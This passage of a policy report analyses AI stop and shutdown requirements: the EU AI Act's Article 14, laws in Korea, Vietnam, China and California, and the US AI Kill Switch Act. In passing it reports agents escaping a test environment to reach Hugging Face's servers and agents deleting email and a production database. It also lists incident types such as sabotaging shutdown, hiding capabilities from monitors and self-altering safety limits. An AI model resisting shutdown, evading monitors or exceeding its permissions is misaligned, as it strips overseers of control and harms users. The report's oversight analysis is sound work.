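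Perez resolved the disagreements using rules set after both models had finished coding and after a preview of 200 incidents, but before the full resolution began. A check of 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed led to corrections in five. No agreement rate exists for the choice between missing authority and missing technology, because the study recorded that choice only after disagreements were resolved. The models also agreed less on a system's autonomy than on what stopped it, so the 5-to-30 split needs particular caution.

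The overall result depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified. The study classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps because victims mainly lacked a legal duty on someone to act and a remedy that worked across borders. But it also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a reason to class the gap as technical. If more than 190 of the 506 authority cases were reclassified as technical, missing technology would become the more common problem overall. The same change would only strengthen the result for agentic systems, where missing technology is already the more common problem.

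Selection bias is a greater problem for the finding that nothing stopped 80% of the systems. The database contains publicly reported incidents, and a stop that works quietly seldom becomes news. If the furniture maker's clerk cancels the hinge order before it goes out, nobody will file a report. The database accepts near harms but does not label them, so nobody can tell how many it contains. The 80% is therefore the share of reported incidents that no one interrupted, and the failure rate of stop controls could be much lower. People are also more likely to report public harms such as deepfakes than a company's internal failures. In addition, at least half of the incidents happened before 2025, when far fewer people used software agents.

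## The EU's stop-button rule and binding rules elsewhere

In 506 of the incidents Perez studied, the missing element was the legal authority to halt a system or make someone else halt it. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, creates some of that authority and requires certain AI systems to have a stop function. But this requirement will not apply before December 2027, and many of today's agents may never have to meet it.

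### What the overseer must be able to do

The rule covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

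The provider owes this duty to the deployer, but its wording is somewhat open to interpretation. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider might therefore claim that instructions for disabling an agent's account are enough. Perez points to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, under which the system should also have built-in limits it cannot override. Such limits would matter for an agent that can edit its own settings, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

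Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer should find the stop procedure there. The provider must also assess these measures in its technical documentation before sale. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance, so a customer who needs the stop button may be the first outsider to try it.

### Two agents and the high-risk test

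The Act classifies AI systems mainly by the use their provider intends, so an agent is not high-risk just because it acts independently. AI can be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Otherwise its intended use must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

An agent that scores job applications, rejects the weakest candidates and invites the rest to interview is presumptively high-risk, because Annex III of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Its provider could try to use one of four exceptions, which the law firm Slaughter and May summarises as covering narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, the detection of patterns in decisions,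 and preparatory tasks.

An agent that only converted CVs to a common format might qualify for an exception. The scoring agent would not, because the Act denies these exceptions to systems that profile people, and predicting how well someone will do a job counts as profiling. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter might not exempt the agent either, because a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The provider also could not avoid the rule by dividing the work among three agents that sort, score and write to candidates. According to Slaughter and May, the draft guidelines cover linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

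An agent sold only to book travel is not classed as high-risk, since Annex III does not list travel. Article 14 therefore does not require its provider to include a way to stop it, even if it repeatedly buys the wrong plane tickets.

A general office agent that also books travel is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. If an agent is marketed for any office task, it is easily foreseeable that customers will use it to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. The agent would then need a stop function even for customers who only book flights with it. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements promoted that use.

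A literal reading would cover many of the general assistants in the AI Agent Index. But a provider could avoid this by describing its product more narrowly in all its materials, which would probably cost less than meeting the high-risk requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final guidelines.

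A customer might use the office agent to rank job applicants, a use its provider has excluded. By changing the agent's purpose, the customer would legally become its provider and would have to supply the stop function. The original provider would normally have to give the customer information and technical access. However, Perez notes that the original provider has no such duty if it specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps a product out of the high-risk category can therefore leave a customer responsible for a control it has no means of building.

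The rule would not cover the furniture maker's ordering agent, most coding agents or the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's email, unless their providers market them for a listed use. The Act's categories are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while ordering too many hinges mostly wastes money. As a result, the stop requirement applies to some systems that only advise a human decision-maker, but not to many that can spend money or delete files unsupervised.

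### Who has to act after the sale

The deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk must stop using it. The deployer must also alert the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) and either the provider or the distributor. Other customers can keep using the system. A provider that suspects its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

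The market surveillance authority can also require a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most fifteen working days. If the firm does not do enough, the authority can impose measures itself. Article 14 gives no public authority the right to press the stop button, but a recall can include disabling a system already in use, so the authority can stop one indirectly.

These powers are better suited to withdrawing a defective product than to stopping an out-of-control agent. Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes, while providers have up to fifteen days to report most serious incidents to the authorities, or ten if someone has died. Perez describes the Act's duties as a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

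Providers and deployers that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a much stronger incentive than the $12 million penalty Knight paid.

The Commission has a separate power to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, on which many agents run. This power does not depend on the high-risk test, and providers that refuse face fines on the same scale. Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to withdraw or restrict a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. These risks include people losing the ability to shut it down.

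### Halting a hiring agent halfway

Suppose the hiring agent has 1,000 applications to assess. After it has sent 400 rejections, a recruiter notices that it is rejecting everyone who has taken a career break, and presses stop.

The Act does not define a safe state. Stopping the agent immediately leaves 600 people waiting for an answer, which does little harm for a day or two. The 400 who received rejections are worse off, because some may take other jobs before anyone corrects the mistake. In a reasonable safe state, the agent would send no more messages and keep its scores for review, and the employer would have a list of the people rejected. Perez found no law that sets the order for shutting down an agent's parts or fully specifies what to preserve.

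The Act also only partly settles the recruiter's authority. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which Knight had not done for its router. But it does not specify whether the recruiter may stop the agent over the objection of a hiring manager who needs staff by Monday.

The evidence needed for a stop is even less clear, since one odd rejection could be due to chance and a pattern may take weeks to appear. The deployer decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, relying largely on the provider's instructions. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger". Rejected candidates who compare experiences may be the first to notice the pattern. They can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision and complain to the market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take a complaint into account.

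Finally, Article 14 does not govern when the agent may start again. The recruiter could restart it the same day without knowing why it had treated career breaks as a weakness. If a breach were suspected, a provider or regulator would presumably want the problem fixed first, but otherwise the deployer decides when to resume.

### Why the EU postponed the rule

Article 14 was due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

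A stand-alone system put on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. This gives providers some reason to launch a hiring agent early, but an agent that changes as often as today's products do may soon lose its exemption.

According to Orrick, a main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Harmonised standards give providers a recognised way to show compliance. Without them, competent engineers could disagree about what counts as a safe state for a hiring agent. Small providers would suffer most because they cannot easily pay lawyers and consultants to work it out.

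Digital-rights groups opposed the wider Omnibus package as a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed. The case against delaying the stop function in particular is fairly strong. Job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for it, even though most agent products in the index already documented some way to pause or stop. The EU also kept the January 2027 date for its Machinery Regulation, even though the standards for that law were late too. However, some of the AI Act's many other high-risk requirements are much harder to meet without a standard than the stop-button duty is.

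The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of the Act where fewer obligations apply. The machinery rules still require an industrial robot that uses AI to have an emergency stop, and they describe one in much more detail than Article 14 does.

### The missing standard for human oversight

The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on human oversight, logging and transparency. The Commission does not appear to have cited it in the Official Journal, so providers cannot yet rely on it to be presumed compliant with Article 14. The Omnibus may add to the standards bodies' work because it requires the Commission to request standards that satisfy both the AI Act and the older product laws.

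In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14. National guidance can help a provider prepare, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, and another country's authority could interpret the rule differently. The Omnibus reduces the risk of differing interpretations for some agents by giving the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same firm developed both. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. A national authority would usually still supervise a small firm's hiring agent built on another company's model.

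A useful standard for agents would be specific enough for an engineer to test, like the machinery standard for emergency stops. It would have to state whether pressing stop also ends scheduled runs and sub-agents, and how quickly their credentials stop working. If the standard only repeats that a stop function must exist, providers could comply with controls like those that failed in Khan's tests.

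### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez's survey covers forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding stop requirements, which differ greatly in what must be stopped.

| Law | Who stops it | What leads to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer or provider; authorities can require a recall | The overseer's judgement, or a suspected risk or breach |
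| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developer, provider or user, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developer or provider, on its own initiative or at an agency's demand | A serious incident |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The firm, on a minister's order | A breach found in an investigation |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Provider; regulators can order a suspension | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
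| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider; regulators can order the service to stop | A major security threat, or an uncorrected or serious violation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider revokes a licence; the licensee must stop using the system | The licensee removes the system's ability to label AI content |

Only the first three target a running system. The others suspend a service, halt the spread of content or withdraw a right to use the system. California's law gives the provider 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

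Seven out of forty understates how common stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all dealing with much the same problem, and about a dozen are pledges, standards or company policies that could not impose a general legal duty. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as the EU's trading rules, whose kill function is more precise than anything in the seven. The survey's more important finding, which does not depend on the count, is that none of the seven fully explains how several firms should coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

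### Korea and Vietnam let officials intervene

Article 60 of Korea's 2020 informatization act lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, provider or user, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. Unlike the EU's duty to suspend, this power does not depend on the firm's own view of the danger.

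However, the same article only allows the science minister to recommend that firms build a shutdown function. A firm without one could receive an order it cannot carry out, and might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, does not require firms to have a shutdown function either. It requires them to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and it funds research into emergency shutdown.

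Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can also require a suspension when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility of any national instrument in the survey.

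That rule is limited because it applies only after a serious incident. A temporary provision goes further for systems already running when the law took effect. The responsible authority can request that such a system be stopped if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power lasts until those systems must comply fully, which is September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance and March 2027 in other sectors. It would be more useful if it were permanent and covered new systems too.

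### China's rules are moving towards agents

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are mainly about content, so an agent that placed too many purchase orders would not obviously break them. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the system. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious.

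China's 2026 measures on human-like AI come closer to a stop rule. A provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit functions or stop providing the service, and keep the relevant records. The record-keeping duty is the partial exception to Perez's finding that laws do not specify what to preserve. Providers must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service. However, the measures cover only services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so an ordinary office agent falls outside them.

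The measures took effect on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that, shortly before then, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents in their chatbots. The highest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for either company. The regulators' power to order a whole service to stop probably concerned them more.

China addressed agents more directly in policy guidelines that three government bodies issued in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The guidelines call for separating decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and use measures such as registration, testing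 and product recalls. Oversight of office agents is lighter and relies largely on self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

The guidelines are instructions for developing policy and do not give providers a specific duty to build a stop control. In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other organisations launched a voluntary convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including security safeguards and internal oversight, but not a stop control as such.

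A binding rule may come from China's standards bodies. In July they published draft security requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that a project to write a mandatory national standard for agents had also recently won approval. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, whereas the EU's harmonised standards are voluntary. If the Chinese agent standard requires a stop control, it could cover the office and shopping agents that the EU's high-risk test excludes.

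## The US AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law requires American AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require this of the largest companies and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. California's legislature passed a bill with a narrower requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### California's full-shutdown duty

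The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some versions of them that were expensive to adapt. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly halt the training, the model, and every derivative that the developer controlled. When using this ability, the developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

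The shutdown duty would have applied from before training, so it would have covered a model still in internal tests. The developer would have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down, but it could have chosen those conditions itself. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model, which would have given a second company a way to stop the training.

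The shutdown duty angered supporters of open-source AI, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people download. The early wording was unclear about whether the duty covered those copies. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, records that one draft referred to copies held by any "person", and that an amendment narrowed this to the original developer and operators of computing clusters. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a June amendment then limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not apply those words to the original model. The legislature applied them to the original model in the final version.

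CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warning that a kill switch would hold back students and researchers who rely on open models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". The bill's sponsor, Wiener (2024), replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

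Wiener's reply addressed published weights but not hosted models, which most entrepreneurs would use through the developer's own service. However, a company can already withdraw a model it hosts, with or without a shutdown law. Requiring developers to give notice or keep an older version running would do more to help firms that depend on a model, but SB 1047's shutdown clause required neither.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the shutdown duty. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". In 2025 a California State Assembly committee amended a later AI safety bill to make large developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, without requiring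 them to be able to do so.

### Which companies H.R. 9917 would cover

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They presented it partly as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

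The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

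SB 1047 used cloud prices at the start of training, whereas H.R. 9917 refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date. If that means the current price, the bill would no longer cover a model that cost $150 million to train once cloud prices had fallen by more than a third, even though the model would be just as capable.

Suppose a large provider earns $5 billion a year by selling access to a model that cost $300 million to train. A start-up earns $20 million a year from an ordering agent built on that model, and the furniture maker uses this agent. A third company publishes the weights of a model that also cost $300 million to train, and anyone can download them for free.

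| Company | Over $100 million of computing | Hosted service | At least $500 million in revenue | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent start-up | Yes, through the provider's model | Yes | No | No |
| Publisher of free weights | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

The provider would have to comply for its models and probably also for its own agent products, because the bill defines AI systems to include software that uses AI to operate autonomously.

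The start-up would have no duties under the bill. In the TechTarget interview, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the first firms to build systems on their models, and she expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. The bill would therefore require a stop control at the provider but not in the agent itself. If DHS ordered the provider to stop, the start-up's agent could keep running and might switch to another model.

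Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is a reasonable reading for a company that only publishes weights as free downloads. But the bill could cover a cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting the same weights, because coverage depends on who operates a system rather than who trained it.

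CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the national-security capabilities of the systems, and how developers make their weights available.

### What a covered company must be able to do

CISA would also have to write a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

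- stop the system from generating responses
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the system down.

Suspending a single account would be the least disruptive option, since the provider could cut off one runaway agent without affecting other customers. It would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because the company did not know which of its users were foreign nationals.

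The bill does not define "shut down". CISA would have to decide whether it includes an agent's scheduled tasks, sub-agents and credentials.

CISA would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say developers would have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill's text lets CISA decide whether to require this. CISA would also decide whether to require the backup, which is the bill's closest equivalent to a safe state for a customer's work.

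The rule is due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to comply for three months without guidance, a problem that makers of industrial machines in the EU already face. CISA could avoid this by giving the rule a later effective date. Ninety days is also very little time to write a technical rule. NHTSA took more than two years to finish its rule on automatic braking after Congress told it to write one.

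The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown controls. It also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it the following week, so CISA would need to require regular tests in its rule.

### From an incident to a shutdown order

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

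- **Interference:** sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- **Serious harm:** behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment:** a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

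A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, so DHS might not find out until after the harm had occurred. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could order the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.

The company would have to preserve the system's weights and activity records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic check, and report the incident to Congress. Perez found no comparable step in the EU's AI Act.

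A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, so in the first week the only review the company could count on would come from DHS, which issued the order.

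The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for returning a system to service. A company that received an order would have to negotiate its system's return with the government, as Anthropic did in June.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its technology, and the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times that amount. For a provider earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and defying an order might cost less than obeying it. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

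### Why the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach

All four kinds of covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the breach that helped prompt the bill "occurred during an internal evaluation". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the breach may not qualify for a shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second difficulty, since the test used a model OpenAI had not released and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

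DHS could reasonably argue that the exclusion did not cover the whole episode. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. One of the models involved was also already on sale. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied throughout.

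Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because testers often try to make a model resist shutdown and should not have to report each success as an emergency. Congress could limit the exclusion to tests that stay contained, so that it ends as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

The sponsors say the bill also addresses the problems that led to June's withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but that case fits the bill's text no better. According to Roll Call, the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This did not involve a system pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. Weak safeguards alone are not a covered incident, so in the same situation officials would probably have to use export controls again, which H.R. 9917 would not prevent.

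### The case for the bill

June's order supports the sponsors' argument that the government needs a proper procedure. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that set no risk thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A statute that names the official, lists the triggers and provides for court review would be an improvement, even if the triggers need work.

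Supporters also want a guarantee that companies can stop their own systems. Large providers already have much of this ability. Anthropic, for example, took two models offline within hours. For these providers, the bill would mainly add narrower controls, records and outside verification, and keep them from letting the ability lapse. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers who can monitor and halt their agents will win customers their competitors can't. If he is right, some companies would build these controls without a law.

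The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question did not cover whether DHS should be able to order companies to use that capability, the more contentious part of the bill.

Lieu's article also mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. A federal order would not have helped, because an agent can delete a database long before an official could consult two others. A limit on the agent's permissions might have prevented the deletion.

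### Vague triggers and government misuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticises kill-switch proposals for not making clear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides but is much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified.

Only one of the four kinds of incident requires a minimum amount of harm. Loss of control includes disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define, and the bill's examples do not limit the general definition. Read literally, the definition could cover an agent that deletes a user's email after being told to ask first. DHS would presumably not shut down a model over that, and any order would have to be proportionate. But companies would still need to know which incidents to report, and an official looking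 for a pretext could easily find one. Lieu says the power is for models that pose "a catastrophic risk", and Congress could write that condition into the definition.

Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The requirement to consult is a weak check, because the president can dismiss all three officials involved. The power could also influence a company without any order, if its executives feared one during an unrelated dispute with the government. The public might learn little, since the bill exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

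The sponsors respond that the bill provides a defined process, with a report to Congress and review by a court. Those safeguards apply only after the system has stopped, and the report has no deadline. Congress could let DHS act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days. California's phone kill-switch law is a partial precedent because it generally requires a judge's order before a government agency can have phones locked to interrupt communications.

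### Dependent services and copied models

Lofgren's warning about firms that build on a model also applies to H.R. 9917, under which DHS could order a provider to stop a system that a hospital or power company depends on. Lieu replies that the response is "graduated by design", with a shutdown only "when nothing less will do". The bill requires an order to be proportionate but does not require DHS to try a milder measure first. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rule, but the bill does not repeat that instruction for emergency orders.

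The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its headline that the switch would itself cause a disaster. One realistic danger is that attackers could take control of the switch and cut off every service that relied on the model, much as attackers locked Australian iPhones in 2014. CISA could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, although this would also slow legitimate shutdowns.

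Bhargava expects some opposition because the controls would be expensive for companies to build and existing systems may lack them. Lieu says the bill would not slow model development and compares it to crash testing for cars. The comparison is loose because crash tests happen before sale and H.R. 9917 requires no testing.

The bill can do least about copied models, and Lieu has called open-weight models "a difficult problem". Chinese open-weight models are catching up with American ones, so a customer who lost access to a hosted model could switch to one of those, which no American provider can shut down. Lieu has not ruled out adding open-weight models to an "alert system" later. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to H.R. 9917, because it uses the same $100 million threshold and could make people overconfident about what the government can stop.

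### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. If that doesn't happen, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill's prospects may be better then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post.

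Three rival proposals put more emphasis on checking models and less on halting them in an emergency. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes what appears to be the same bill, which would have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine the most powerful models. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Trahan's revised version would keep state laws that give more protection. It sets no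 binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would not be based on a fixed technical test.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Refusing a release disrupts much less than shutting down a model already in use, because no hospital or business depends on it yet. But a regulator cannot foresee everything an agent will do after release, so approval would not remove the need for a way to halt it.

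The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice problems during internal tests, which H.R. 9917 largely excludes. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to build stop controls that work before an official has to intervene. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

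## When firms adopted stop features and what made them work

The bills before Congress would require some companies to be able to halt their AI systems, but the reasons a firm adds a stop control may do little to make it work or to get people to use it in time. Most products in the AI Agent Index had a documented way to stop the agent, yet some of the controls that Khan tested let actions through. Knight Capital was able to halt its router but took 45 minutes to do it.

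### The cases side by side

| Feature | Who bears the harm | Cost of the feature | Can buyers see its quality? | Test of success | Mandate | Who checks | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stops and guards | Workers | Probably small next to the machine | Partly | Detailed standards | In force in the EU | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside assessor | Bridge a guard switch |
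| Mower blade stop | User | About $31 | Yes, by letting go of the handle | Blade stops within three seconds | In force since 1982 | Maker tests and certifies | Tie the control down |
| Saw contact detection | User, employer or insurer | Could double a basic saw's price | Hardly | Cut of at most 3.5 mm (proposed) | Proposed, then dropped | Nobody officially | Leave the bypass mode on |
| Generator shut-off | User and household | Low for the sensor | Hardly | Two rival standards | Proposed, still pending | CPSC tracks uptake | No figures |
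| Seat-belt interlock | Mainly the driver | Mostly daily nuisance | Yes | Engine will not start | In force for 14 months | NHTSA | Unplug a connector |
| Automatic braking | Driver and others on the road | Sensors and software | Yes, from ratings | Easy in the pledge, hard in the rule | Possible during the pledge, now due in 2029 | Makers attested, NHTSA and IIHS published | Little reason to |
| Phone lock | Owners, including future victims | Software and servers | Hardly, before a theft | Must survive a reset (California) | Passed within months of the pledge | Public prosecutors | Owners decline it, thieves steal passwords |
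| Trading kill function | Trading firm and other investors | Low for Citigroup's missing blocks | Often built in-house | One decision withdraws all orders | In force in the EU | The firm each year, then supervisors | Override warnings, raise limits |
| AI agent stop control | Deployer and outsiders | Low for a button | Hardly | Apparently none | None for most agents | Mostly nobody | Turn on automatic approval |
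| Stop function for high-risk AI (EU) | People the system judges | Unclear without a standard | Hardly | Standard still missing | From December 2027 | Usually the provider | Sell the product for other uses |
| Shutdown of large hosted models (US) | Outsiders, and customers cut off | Low for all users at once, high for selected ones | No | None in the bill | Proposed | DHS, after an order | Switch to another model |

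Eleven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor, but cost clearly matters. Contact detection is expensive and still rare, while the cheaper phone lock and generator sensor spread without a federal mandate. Low cost does not guarantee adoption, though. Citigroup's London desk lacked some inexpensive blocks until after its 2022 error.

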